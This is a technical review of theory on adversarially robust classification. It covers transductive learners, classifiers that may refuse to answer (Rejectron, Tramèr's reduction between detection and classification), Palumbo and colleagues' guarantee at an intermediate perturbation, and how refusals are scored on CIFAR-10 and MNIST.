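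If OPT(2ε) is 30%, the bound is at least 60% no matter how much data there is, which is worse than the 50% error from guessing between two labels. If OPT(ε) were 10% in the same problem, the agnostic bound for a fixed classifier would approach 10% as the data grew.

The loss can actually occur. In the example with points at 0 and 1 and ε = 0.4, the cut at 0.5 fails the second requirement on the entire batch, so the learner picks a classifier that gets about half of the batch wrong.

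### Arbitrary test inputs and the option to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues had already studied a harder version of the problem in 2020, in which no budget limits the attacker's changes but the learner may refuse to label an input. They assume that some classifier f in the class gives the true label of every input, including those the attacker makes up. When the attacker does have a budget, this assumption amounts to OPT(ε) = 0, which is how Palumbo and colleagues list it. An altered picture of a horse still shows a horse, so f labels every allowed copy correctly.

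Against such an attacker, the learner needs both the batch and the option to refuse. If the learner had to answer every input, the attacker could submit inputs unlike anything in the training data, whose labels the learner cannot know. If the learner had to fix its rule for refusing before seeing the batch, the attacker could find one input that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, and submit it a thousand times. Seeing the batch first helps because a thousand copies stand out, even though a single copy may look ordinary.

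Suppose, for example, that each classifier labels one interval on a line "positive" and everything else "negative", and that all the training examples are negative. The true interval must then lie in one of the gaps between the training examples. A learner that sees the whole batch of test inputs can count how many fall in each gap. It can refuse to classify the inputs in any gap that contains more than k, and answer "negative" to the rest. It then makes at most k mistakes, wherever the interval is.

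Their algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Train a classifier h on the training examples in the ordinary way.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share η of the test batch, counting only inputs that the learner hasn't yet refused.
3. Refuse every input on which the two disagree, then return to step 2. Stop when no such classifier exists.

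When two classifiers fit the training data equally well and disagree about an input, the data don't determine its label. The search in step 2 needs only ordinary training on an artificial dataset. This dataset contains each test input that the learner still accepts, labelled with the opposite of h's label, and n + 1 copies of each training example, labelled with h's label. Because of the extra copies, disagreeing with h on even one training example adds more errors than disagreeing with h on every test input could remove.

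Rejectron makes few errors because the true classifier f is a candidate in step 2. Both f and h are correct on all the training examples, so they agree there. If h misclassified accepted inputs making up more than a share η of the batch, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

It also rarely refuses a clean input. It never refuses a training example, and clean test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. But this argument weakens as the number of rounds grows, because each round adds another classifier to the rule for refusing, and a more complicated rule can fit the training examples by luck. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), after T rounds the share of clean test inputs refused is, with high probability, at most

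(d(T + 1) log 2n + log 1/δ) / n.

Each round refuses more than a share η of the batch, so there are at most 1/η rounds. A small η means few errors but potentially many rounds, and so more refusals of clean inputs. With the best balance, both the share of errors and the share of clean inputs refused are at most

√((2d log 2n + log 1/δ) / n).

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this is about 17%, compared with 1.5% for the transductive learner that can't refuse. Reaching 1.5% would take about two million training examples and as many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can improve on this rate for every class, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

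The guarantee limits refusals only on inputs the attacker did not change. If the attacker slightly changes every image in the batch, Rejectron may refuse them all without violating the guarantee. Palumbo and colleagues also note that the method did poorly with deep networks under strong attacks.

### How much the model depends on a perfect classifier

Most later theory replaces the attacker's batch with inputs drawn from an arbitrary second distribution, a setting called PQ learning. The guarantees weaken quickly if no classifier in the class is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the best classifier has an error of λ on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can always keep both its errors and its refusals below the order of √λ. Reducing λ a hundredfold therefore lowers this limit only tenfold.

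*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a learner that refuses at most a share ρ of clean inputs can't in general get its error below the order of λ/ρ, even with unlimited data and computation. If it refuses 10% of them, the limit is on the order of 10λ. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) treats the realisable case as the main one of interest when an attacker picks inputs one by one, because without realisability or a similar assumption, nothing connects the test labels to the training labels.

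Researchers have made more progress on computation. Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the classifier with the fewest errors, and finding it can be intractable even for simple classes of classifiers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) trains its classifier by polynomial regression instead, and uses a separate filtering procedure to decide which inputs to refuse.

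Another line of work does without the clean training set and the batch. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a stream of T inputs, most of them from a fixed distribution and some from an attacker. The learner answers or refuses each input as it arrives and then sees the true label. Edelman and Goel prove that a learner that doesn't know the clean distribution may make on the order of √T mistakes and wrong refusals, even when d = 1. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that √(dT) is achievable if the attacker doesn't adapt to the learner, and that on the order of d log T mistakes are enough if the learner knows the distribution. Dividing √(dT) by T gives a per-input rate of √(d/T), which has the same form as Rejectron's. Edelman and Goel still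 assume that one classifier in the class labels every input correctly, including the attacker's.

### What remains of the advantage

In 2024, Palumbo and colleagues still counted linear dependence on d among the benefits of adding transduction. This original advantage has since disappeared, because the 2026 bounds for fixed classifiers by Montasser and by Hanneke and Shaeiri are also linear in d and assume only OPT(ε) = 0.

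The new bounds also apply to the transductive setting, because a learner can train a fixed classifier, ignore the batch until it has to label it, and have an expected error no higher than before. A transductive learner can therefore compete with OPT(ε) instead of OPT(2ε), which Montasser and colleagues left as an open question in 2021, and it can do so without the exponential dependence. In the worst case, no transductive learner can do better by more than a constant factor, because unlabelled test inputs don't improve the worst-case rate even without an attacker.

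Turning a transductive learner into a fixed classifier is harder. When there is no attacker, a developer can do it by hiding each new input in a batch of held-out training examples. But if the new input may have been attacked, the held-out examples need to be altered too, and the developer doesn't know how the attacker would alter them. If they stay clean, the attacker can focus on the one new input, whereas in a real test batch it has to find a single set of changes that causes mistakes on many inputs at once.

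Several smaller advantages may remain, including the size of the proven constants. Hanneke and Shaeiri's explicit bound on the expected error is about 60d/n, which is 6% for d = 10 and n = 10,000. The transductive bound gives 1.5%, and its factor of log 2n stays below 60 for any realistic amount of data. But the 60 comes from a proof written to be short, and the transductive bound needs the stronger assumption.

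The transductive learner also outputs a single classifier from the class, which it finds in one search, whereas a vote may need about d\* complete training runs. But it has to start again with every new batch of test inputs, while a vote can be trained once and reused. Its search also differs from RERM because the test inputs have no labels.

The 2021 theorem allows for altered training inputs, while the 2026 theorems assume clean ones. The 2021 theorem also gives a smaller bound when the perturbation sets leave few ways to label the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open how much the number of examples needed for a fixed classifier falls in such cases.

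A defence still needs to see the batch of test inputs when nothing limits how far an attacker can alter them. The 2026 bounds for fixed classifiers hold only if each altered input stays inside a known perturbation set, so they give no protection against an attacker who finds one mistake outside those sets and repeats it.

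## Letting the classifier refuse to answer

When the attacker can change each input only by a limited amount, seeing the test batch helps the classifier less than it once seemed to. Letting the classifier refuse to answer has a clearer benefit, because it can double the size of the change the classifier withstands, as long as refusing an attacked input counts as a success.

In the earlier example, with the A examples at 0, the B examples at 1 and a cut at 0.5, a classifier that always answers gets at least half the examples wrong if the attacker can move each point by 0.6. If the classifier instead refuses to answer within 0.3 of the cut, between 0.2 and 0.8, it still answers correctly at 0 and at 1. The attacker would have to move an A example to 0.8 to get a wrong answer, but can move it only as far as 0.6, where the classifier refuses. The same holds for the B examples in the other direction,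 so the classifier makes no errors.

### Doubling the budget

Tramèr proved that this works in general. The proof turns any classifier h that always answers into a selective classifier. On an input z, the selective classifier checks whether h gives every point within ε/2 of z the same label. It answers with that label if so, and otherwise z is within ε/2 of h's decision boundary and the selective classifier refuses.

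Suppose that h is robust at ε/2 on a clean image x with true label y, so that it labels everything within ε/2 of x as y. Then the selective classifier makes no error on x at the full budget ε:

1. If the attacker leaves x alone, every point within ε/2 of it has the label y, so the selective classifier answers y.
2. If the attacker submits some z within ε of x, the selective classifier may refuse, which is not an error.
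3. If it answers, h must give every point within ε/2 of z the same label as z. Consider the point halfway between x and z. It is at most ε/2 from each, so it lies in both balls. Because it lies in the ball around x, its label is y. Because it lies in the ball around z, its label is also h(z). So h(z) = y, and the answer is correct.

The converse holds too. If h gives a wrong label somewhere within ε/2 of x, the selective classifier either refuses x itself or mislabels it, and both are errors on a clean image. So the two error rates are equal:

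robust error with refusals at ε = robust error of h at ε/2.

This argument applies to each image separately and does not assume that h is perfect. If h is robust on 60% of images at ε/2, the selective classifier handles 60% correctly at ε. Unlike the theorems for the realisable case, this result holds at any error rate, so it shows one way a defence can do well on data that violate those theorems' assumptions.

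The drawback is that the selective classifier refuses some clean images that h labels correctly. If h labels 90% of clean images correctly but is robust at ε/2 on only 75%, the selective classifier answers correctly on only 75% and refuses at least 15%.

Tramèr states the result for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a point halfway between the original input and the attacker's. Suppose any two different inputs are at distance 1 and ε is 1. A ball of radius 1/2 then contains only its centre, so the selective classifier never refuses, and the attacker can submit any input it mislabels. Halfway points always exist under the norms that researchers use for images.

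### Turning refusals back into answers

The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a selective classifier that is robust at ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that always answers and is robust at ε/2. If the selective classifier answers on an input z, the new classifier gives the same answer. If it refuses, the new classifier looks for a point within ε/2 of z that the selective classifier accepts and uses that point's label. If no such point exists, it guesses.

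Suppose the selective classifier handles a clean image x correctly at ε, and z is an altered copy within ε/2 of x. The search always finds an accepted point, because x itself is close enough to z and the selective classifier accepts it. Any accepted point the search finds is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, where the selective classifier can't give a wrong answer, so the label is correct.

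Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. The clean image corresponds to the original message and the attack to the noise.

Neither construction is practical as it stands, because each has to search a whole ball of inputs. Within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph, each of the image's 3,072 numbers can take up to nine values, so there are up to about 10^2,931 images to check. No known shortcut always finds the required point for a neural network.

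Neither construction needs more training data, since both only query a finished classifier. So if robust classification at some radius needs a lot of data, robust detection at twice that radius does too. Results about computation don't carry over this way, because turning a selective classifier back into an ordinary one could take an impractical amount of computation. In Bubeck and colleagues' artificial task, for example, efficient algorithms of a broad type can't find a robust classifier, but a robust selective classifier might still be easy to find.

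### A check on papers about detection

Tramèr first used the reduction to judge whether the very high detection rates some researchers had reported were believable. It is hard to tell directly whether a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 is plausible, but by the reduction, such a detector implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier known at the time had about 79% at 4/255 without extra data.

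Tramèr examined 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, the results for a 2019 CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and others amounted to a robust accuracy of at least 75% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another detector supposedly had at least 74% robust accuracy on MNIST against changes of length 8.9. That length is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

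Most of these papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade detection. Later attacks broke several of the detectors.

The implied classifier is inefficient, and Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether robust classification is easy with unlimited computing power, but gives reasons to doubt it. The implied classifier uses its extra computation only when it labels an input, and robust classifiers don't seem to lack computation, since adversarial training can already fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. Results for certified defences also closely match the reduction. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and an efficient certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

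Detection is still hard when the attacker knows about the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave an ordinary classifier unchanged and train a second network to check its labels. The system refuses an input if the second network scores the label as too unlikely. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 57% of the altered images that fooled the classifier also got past the second network, while the system refused about 5.5% of clean images. Under a Euclidean attack unlike those used to train the second network, about 96% got past. These results easily pass Tramèr's check because they don't imply any remarkable result about classification.

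In *Two Heads are Better than One*, an earlier version of their paper, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) applied the check to their own defence and noted that its score, 73.9%, was below the 79% known for classifiers at half the budget. The defence later scored 81.6%, which is above 79%, but classifiers had also improved by then. In any case, the proof covers only fixed selective classifiers, so it doesn't apply to this defence, which retrains on every batch.

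### Searching for a nearby label change

A practical version replaces the exhaustive search with an attack. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, first built and tested such a defence systematically, and Palumbo and colleagues use the same idea. The defence records the network's label for an input, then runs PGD within the rejection radius to make that label less likely. If the label has changed by the end, the defence refuses to answer. This takes about as much computation as attacking the image once.

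Every label change that PGD finds is real, so the practical rule never refuses an input that the exhaustive rule would accept. But PGD can miss a label change, and then the defence accepts an input it should have refused. An attacker can look for such inputs. A certified rule can instead refuse inputs it should accept, because it refuses whenever it can't prove that the label is constant nearby.

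Either rule works better with a robust network, whose decision boundary is further from the clean images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) confirms this for a certified detector that relies on the distance to the boundary, reporting a better trade-off between catching attacks and refusing clean images after adversarial training.

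To beat a rule of this kind, the attacker must push an image far enough past the boundary that the search doesn't get back across it. Palumbo and colleagues' attack therefore optimises for both a wrong label and distance from the boundary. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with refusals, robust accuracy was 59.2% under AutoAttack and 45.8% under their attack.

They then tested whether the practical rule performs as well as the exhaustive one should in theory. They trained networks against perturbations of up to 4/255, added the option to refuse, and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. For comparison, they attacked networks without that option at 4/255. According to the reduction, the two scores should be equal.

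| Network and dataset | Always answers, trained and attacked at 8/255 | Always answers, trained and attacked at 4/255 | May refuse, trained at 4/255 and attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The scores agree to within a tenth of a point, and refusing adds between 9 and 17 points at the full budget. Part of the agreement follows from the setup, because with a rejection radius of 4/255 the selective classifier fails on every clean image that has a label change within 4/255, and those are the images on which the ordinary classifier fails. But the attack at 8/255 found hardly any further failures, so PGD seems to miss few of the label changes that matter.

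These scores call for some caution because they all come from PGD attacks. A better attack might lower them, and not necessarily by the same amount. Palumbo and colleagues also say they usually set the rejection radius to a quarter of the budget, which here is 2/255. If they did so in this test, the reduction would not predict equal scores. Their figures for adversarial training with refusals also vary a good deal elsewhere in the paper. On CIFAR-10, the figure is 63.4% in the main comparison but 45.8% in the comparison of attacks, although both come from the same type of attack.

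Refusing also does not make up for weak training. The WideResNet reached 60.1% with refusals, but another team's network with the same architecture reached 67.3% at 8/255 under AutoAttack without refusing any inputs.

### Choosing the rejection radius

The proof still works if the selective classifier refuses within some other distance r of the boundary. To accept a clean image and get it right, h must be correct everywhere within r of it. To rule out a wrong answer on an attacked image, h only has to be correct within ε − r of the clean one, because the accepted ball around the attacked image reaches back that far. So it is enough for h to be robust at the larger of r and ε − r. This is smallest at r = ε/2. With r = ε/4, h has to be robust at 3ε/4. (The theorem that combines refusal with transduction uses ε/3, for reasons specific to that setting.)

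A larger radius also means more refusals. When Palumbo and colleagues varied the radius on MNIST, robust accuracy stayed about the same, but refusals rose quickly on attacked images and slowly on clean ones. With a radius equal to the whole budget, their full defence refused 94.9% of attacked images and 10.8% of clean ones. They warn that the clean figure is unreliable for this defence, because the defence trains on the images the attacker submits, which may not include the clean versions.

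It makes sense that clean refusals rise slowly on MNIST. The rule refuses a clean image only if a change within the rejection radius can alter its label, and a robust MNIST network has few such images even at a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell by more than 40 percentage points under twenty steps of PGD at 8/255. If the rule used the same attack as its search, it would refuse more than 40% of clean images.

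Chen and colleagues avoid this by setting the radius so that the defence refuses about 5% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10 this gives a radius of about 1.4/255, roughly a sixth of the 8/255 budget. Their adversarially trained network still had 56.7% robust accuracy with refusals at that budget, against a combination of attacks designed for the defence.

### What a refusal costs

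In all of these scores, refusing an attacked image counts as a success. On MNIST, Palumbo and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 96.8% for adversarial training with refusals, but under attack this classifier refused 85.2% of the images, so it labelled at most 14.8% correctly. The same kind of training without refusals labelled 89.7% correctly under AutoAttack. Going by these figures, refusing is an improvement only if a refusal is less than about a twelfth as harmful as a wrong label.

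An attacker who wants to deny service can therefore succeed while the defence gets a nearly perfect score. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to read an altered speed-limit sign. Refusing may still be safer than misreading the sign, but the car may have no way to respond, and a person may have to step in.

Whether a refusal does harm depends mainly on what the attacker wants. Someone who alters a photograph to get past a face-recognition lock gains nothing from a refusal, because the door stays shut. Nor does someone trying to get a banned image past a filter, if the filter blocks whatever it can't classify or sends it to a moderator. In such cases it is reasonable to assume that refusals do no harm, provided there aren't enough of them to overwhelm the moderators. The assumption is a poor one when the attacker tampers with other people's inputs, or when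 the system has to act at once and has no safe default.

The scoring rule also stops penalising refusals once an image has been changed, even if the change is too small to see. Chen and colleagues show that a defence can benefit from this. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which refuses when the network's confidence is low, had 75.5% robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.4 and refused only 1.82% of clean images. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02 could make it refuse. Ordinary noise from a camera or from compression might also make it refuse.

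*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) sets out the classical theory of refusal, in which every refusal carries the same fixed penalty and the best policy is to refuse when the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. Chen and colleagues propose a penalty that falls as the attacker's change gets larger, arguing that a barely altered image should be easy to classify. When they counted refusals as errors for changes up to 0.02, the loss of confidence-calibrated training on MNIST rose from 24.5% to 99.4%, while the loss of their own rule, which refuses near the boundary, rose from 9.6% to 9.7%.

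Their rule holds up because its rejection radius r is small. If refusals count as errors for changes up to size c, it is enough for h to be robust to changes up to the larger of r + c and ε − r. When r is about ε/6, this requirement gets stricter only once c exceeds about 2ε/3. When r = ε/2, it gets stricter for any c above 0.

On MNIST, the ranking reverses when refusing more heavily altered images is also penalised. Chen and colleagues tried a penalty that falls gradually from a full error for refusing an untouched image to zero for refusing one altered by the full budget. At a budget of 0.3, their rule's loss was 13.3%, against 9.7% for refusing on low confidence with the same kind of training. When refusals were not penalised, their rule had the lower loss, at 3.9% against 8.4%. On CIFAR-10, their rule still had the lower loss under the gradual penalty, at 44.3% against 50.7%.

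## A guarantee from robustness at an intermediate perturbation

A transductive learner is sure to work only if the class contains a classifier that is robust at twice the attacker's budget. The option to refuse to answer lets a given classifier withstand attacks twice as large. Palumbo and colleagues combined the two and proved a guarantee that holds when OPT(2ε/3) = 0. That radius is a third of what transduction needs on its own, and less than the full ε that a fixed classifier needs if it must always answer.

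Their learner receives n labelled training examples and n test inputs, each of which the attacker may have moved by up to ε. From these it constructs a set of selective classifiers. If OPT(2ε/3) = 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the set makes errors on at most a share

(d log 2n + log 1/δ) / n

of the batch, with logarithms to base 2, whatever the attacker did. The bound limits refusals of clean inputs too, since those count as errors. It is the same as the bound for the transductive learner that always answers.

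However, the theorem allows the set to be empty, in which case the learner has nothing to label the batch with.

The bound also weakens for small batches. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an extension to n training examples and m test inputs, in which the share of errors is at most

(d log(n + m) + log 1/δ) / (m log(1 + n/m)).

The paper has m/n in the last logarithm, but its derivation gives n/m. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the bound rises from 1.5% for a batch of 10,000 to about 4% for 1,000 and about 21% for 100.

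### The proof

Take a clean test input x with true label y, and let z be the input that the attacker submits in its place. The intermediate perturbation is the point a third of the way from x to z:

q = x + (z − x)/3.

It is at most ε/3 from x and at most 2ε/3 from z. If the attacker leaves x alone, all three points coincide. The learner doesn't know q, but suppose for now that it does. The proof then has four steps:

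1. Choose a classifier h from the class that correctly labels everything within ε/3 of each training example, and that gives a single label to everything within ε/3 of each q. As before, any label will do.
2. An attacker with a budget of only ε/3 could have submitted the intermediate points as its batch. So the transductive theorem of Montasser and colleagues applies, with ε/3 in place of ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, h mislabels at most the share of intermediate points given above.
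3. Turn h into a selective classifier that refuses an input if h's label changes anywhere within ε/3 of it. This is Tramèr's construction with a smaller rejection radius.
4. Show that if h is correct at q, the selective classifier makes no error at z.

For the fourth step, suppose first that the attacker did not perturb x. Then q and z are both x, and h gives the same label to every point within ε/3 of x. The selective classifier therefore answers with h(q) = y.

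Now suppose the attacker did change x. If the selective classifier refuses z, it makes no error. If it answers, h must give a single label to everything within ε/3 of z. Since q and z are at most 2ε/3 apart, the point halfway between them is within ε/3 of both. This point has the label h(q) because it lies in the ball around q, and h(z) because it lies in the ball around z. So h(z) = h(q) = y, and the answer is correct.

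Each error on the attacked batch therefore requires h to err at the corresponding intermediate point, and step 2 limits the number of these intermediate errors.

Step 1 requires at least one suitable classifier, and the condition OPT(2ε/3) = 0 ensures that the class contains one. The point q can be ε/3 from x in any direction, so the ball of radius ε/3 around q can reach points 2ε/3 from x. A classifier that is correct everywhere within 2ε/3 of the clean inputs therefore passes step 1 wherever the intermediate points are. For the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the condition requires robustness to perturbations of about 5.3/255, compared with 16/255 for transduction alone.

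The argument works for any symmetric perturbation sets that divide into three equal steps, such as balls under the usual norms. Palumbo and colleagues also prove a more general version in which the attacker may alter the training inputs.

### What the learner can check

The learner receives z and not x, so it can locate q only to within 2ε/3 of z. Palumbo and colleagues' learner therefore requires the label to be constant within ε/3 of each point where q could be. These balls overlap, so their labels must all agree, which means that everything within ε of z must have the same label.

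The transductive learner already required this of the test inputs, so a classifier is again guaranteed to meet the requirement only if it is correct everywhere within 2ε of the clean inputs.

A learner is sound if everything it outputs meets the guarantee, and complete if it always outputs something. Palumbo and colleagues prove that their learner is sound if OPT(2ε/3) = 0, but they can guarantee completeness in general only if OPT(2ε) = 0. On MNIST with the usual budget, the second condition is false for every class of classifiers.

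The summary table in the 2023 preprint by Palumbo and colleagues had a single column for the condition and listed only OPT(2ε/3) = 0 for this theorem, though the text included a warning that the set might be empty. The table in the 2024 version has separate columns for soundness and completeness.

The search also makes the option to refuse redundant. If a classifier gives a single label to everything within ε of each test input, then no test input is within ε/3 of its boundary, and it never refuses anything in the batch. It also gives each altered input the same label as the clean original. It would do just as well without the option to refuse, so when this search succeeds, the theorem adds almost nothing to the 2021 theorem for transduction alone. (The new learner asks for a little less on the training examples, where it requires robustness only at ε/3.)

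The soundness of this search does not depend on OPT(2ε/3) = 0 either. The counting argument of Montasser and colleagues holds for every distribution of data, and they assume that OPT(2ε) = 0 only to ensure that a suitable classifier exists. Whenever their own learner finds a classifier that meets its requirements, the bound therefore applies, whatever the value of OPT.

This changes how to read one of the paper's comparisons. Palumbo and colleagues point out that if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier at radius 6, transduction alone handles a budget of 3, while their method handles a budget of 9. But the 3 comes from a condition for completeness and the 9 from a condition for soundness. Both learners are sure to find a classifier only up to a budget of 3.

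Soundness without completeness is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because the probability 1 − δ includes the cases in which the learner finds no classifier. If the learner finds a classifier for only one batch in a hundred and δ is 1%, every one of those classifiers could be bad without contradicting the theorem.

### An example with thresholds

A small example shows how the proof works and how the search fails. Half of the clean inputs are at −1 with label 0, and the other half are at 1 with label 1. Each classifier in the class has a threshold w, and gives label 1 to inputs at or above w and label 0 to those below. The attacker can move each input by any amount less than ε = 1.5, so ε/3 is 0.5 and 2ε/3 is 1. The threshold 0 is perfectly robust to changes smaller than 1, so OPT(2ε/3) = 0. If the attacker could move inputs by exactly 1.5, OPT(2ε/3) would be one half, since inputs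 of both labels could move by 1 and meet at 0.

The training set contains both −1 and 1. A threshold has to be between −0.5 and 0.5 to be correct at all points less than 0.5 from either of them.

Suppose that the attacker moves a test input from −1 to 0.2. It has moved the input by 1.2, so the intermediate point is at −0.6. Consider two thresholds that both fit the training data:

- The threshold −0.4 is within 0.5 of −0.6, so its label changes near the intermediate point and it fails step 1. It would also have given a wrong answer. Everything within 0.5 of 0.2 is above −0.4, so the selective classifier accepts 0.2 and labels it 1, when the true label is 0.
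- The threshold 0.1 is more than 0.5 from −0.6, so it passes step 1. It is only 0.1 away from 0.2, so the selective classifier refuses that input and makes no error.

Every threshold from −0.1 to 0.5 passes step 1, and all of them reject 0.2. Robustness at the intermediate point is enough to rule out the thresholds that would have been fooled.

But the learner is given only 0.2, so the intermediate point could be anywhere less than 1 away. If it were at 0.1, only thresholds from −0.5 to −0.4 would pass there, and none of them passes at −0.6. To be safe in every case, the learner has to require a single label for everything less than 1.5 from 0.2, which is everything between −1.3 and 1.7. No threshold can satisfy this, because the training data require one between −0.5 and 0.5.

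If the batch contains even one altered input like this, the learner finds no classifier, because a classifier has to meet the requirement at every test input. In this example, the search fails even if the attacker does nothing. Only the threshold 0.5 meets the requirement at −1, and only −0.5 meets it at 1, so no threshold works for a batch that contains both inputs.

### When only one classifier is left

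Palumbo and colleagues give their learner a second way to succeed. The learner also collects every classifier that would be acceptable for at least one possible placing of the intermediate points. If this larger collection contains exactly one classifier, the learner outputs it. The condition OPT(2ε/3) = 0 ensures that some classifier is acceptable for the true intermediate points, so if there is only one candidate, it must be the right one.

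They show that with this rule their learner can succeed where transduction alone fails because the attacker can move every input to 0. Their example has the same inputs and budget as the one above, but the class contains only integer thresholds and their reversals, which give label 1 below the threshold. If the training set contains both −1 and 1, which happens with probability 1 − 2^(1−n), the only classifier that is correct within 0.5 of both is the ordinary threshold at 0. The collection therefore contains only this classifier, and the learner outputs it with a rejection radius of 0.5.

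This selective classifier makes no errors. An input that started at −1 always ends up below 0.5, and one that started at 1 always ends up above −0.5. So any input at 0.5 or above started at 1, any input at −0.5 or below started at −1, and the classifier labels both correctly. It refuses everything in between, where only altered inputs can fall.

The example proves that combining transduction with refusing can beat transduction alone, but the improvement comes entirely from refusing. The training data alone determine the threshold, so the same selective classifier would have made no errors even if the learner had fixed it before any test inputs arrived.

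The escape also depends on there being so few possible thresholds. If the threshold can be any real number, many thresholds are acceptable for some placement of the intermediate points, and the rule doesn't apply. The rule is unlikely to apply to a neural network either, because slightly changing the weights usually gives another network that fits the training data equally well.

### When no classifier is perfect

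For the agnostic case, Palumbo and colleagues prove that the share of errors on the batch is, with high probability, at most

2 · OPT(2ε/3) + a term of order √((d + log 1/δ) / n).

The factor of two arises as it does in the transductive theorem. If h gives a single label to everything within ε/3 of q and labels the clean input x correctly, then it is also correct at q, and the selective classifier makes no error at z. So the selective classifier errs only if h changes its label within ε/3 of q or mislabels x. For a suitable h and enough data, each of these happens on at most about a fraction OPT(2ε/3) of the batch.

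The theorem's bound covers only selective classifiers built from an h that minimises, over the class, the larger of two shares. The first is the share of training examples around which h is wrong somewhere within ε/3, and the second is the share of intermediate points around which h's label varies within ε/3. Finding such an h requires the intermediate points, which the learner doesn't have.

The learner could look for an h that is best for every placing of the intermediate points at once. The bound would then apply, but there may be no such h. In the threshold example, the placings at −0.6 and 0.1 have different best thresholds.

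A learner can measure failures at radius ε, but Palumbo and colleagues note that an h with the fewest such failures may not be best for every placing. They prove only the converse, that any h that is best for every placing also has the fewest failures at radius ε. A learner that picks the h with the fewest failures at radius ε is therefore only sure of the 2021 bound, which approaches 2 · OPT(2ε). In both versions of their paper, the agnostic column of the summary table lists 2 · OPT(2ε/3) without the requirement that h be best for every placing.

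The two bounds could differ greatly. If OPT(2ε/3) is 10% and OPT(2ε) is 50%, the first bound approaches 20% as the amount of data grows, while the second does not rule out every answer being wrong.

### Why a third of the way

Palumbo and colleagues explain why two ways of working with halves don't give the result they want. Halves may seem more natural because Tramèr's construction refuses inputs within ε/2 of the boundary.

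One approach is to apply the transductive theorem to an attack of size ε/2 and then refuse inputs within ε/2 of the boundary. But the theorem controls h only around one point within ε/2 of x, whereas Tramèr's proof requires h to be correct at every such point, because the attacker chooses the direction of the attack.

The argument can be repaired if that one point is exactly halfway between x and z, because z is then within ε/2 of it and must have the same label. But h is then correct at z without refusing anything. The ball around the halfway point also reaches as far as ε from x, so the condition becomes OPT(ε) = 0, which is no better than the condition for a fixed classifier that always answers.

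The other is to require a single label within ε/2 of z. The clean input x may be ε away from z and so outside this ball, in which case its label need not match the label at z. The ball must have radius at least ε to be sure of containing x, and requiring a single label in a ball that large leads back to OPT(2ε) = 0.

We can see what is special about a third by letting q lie any fraction t of the way from x to z. Let r be the rejection radius and also the radius around q within which h must give a single label. The ball around q has to contain x, so that the transductive argument can carry the label back to the clean input. This requires r ≥ tε. The balls around q and z also have to overlap, which requires 2r ≥ (1 − t)ε. With the smallest r that satisfies both, the requirements are:

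| Position of q | Rejection radius r | Robustness needed around the clean input | Single label demanded around z if q is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the clean input | ε/2 | ε/2 | 3ε/2 |
| A third of the way | ε/3 | 2ε/3 | ε |
| Halfway | ε/2 | ε | ε |

A third is the smallest fraction for which the learner has to require a single label only within ε of z. If the locations of the clean inputs were known, the first row would be better, because it would need a classifier robust only at ε/2. The proof would then be the same as Tramèr's.

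A transductive learner can't use the first row, because it doesn't know the clean versions of its test inputs. But its training examples are clean. If robustness around those carries over to new inputs, the learner doesn't need the intermediate points.

### A simpler guarantee at half the budget

The 2026 bounds for fixed classifiers show that robustness does carry over, with a number of examples proportional to d. Combined with Tramèr's construction, they give a guarantee in two steps:

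1. Learn a classifier with Hanneke and Shaeiri's vote among robustly trained classifiers, using balls of radius ε/2 as the perturbation sets. If OPT(ε/2) = 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust error at ε/2 is at most C · (d + log 1/δ) / n, for some constant C.
2. Refuse every input within ε/2 of the vote's decision boundary. By Tramèr's argument, the robust error with refusals at the full budget ε is the same as the robust error without refusals at ε/2.

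The result is a selective classifier with

robust error with refusals at ε ≤ C · (d + log 1/δ) / n.

No published paper appears to state this bound, though it follows directly from combining the two results. Tramèr comes closest, remarking that his constructions leave the number of training examples unchanged. Montasser's version of the vote would work equally well in the first step when OPT(ε/2) = 0.

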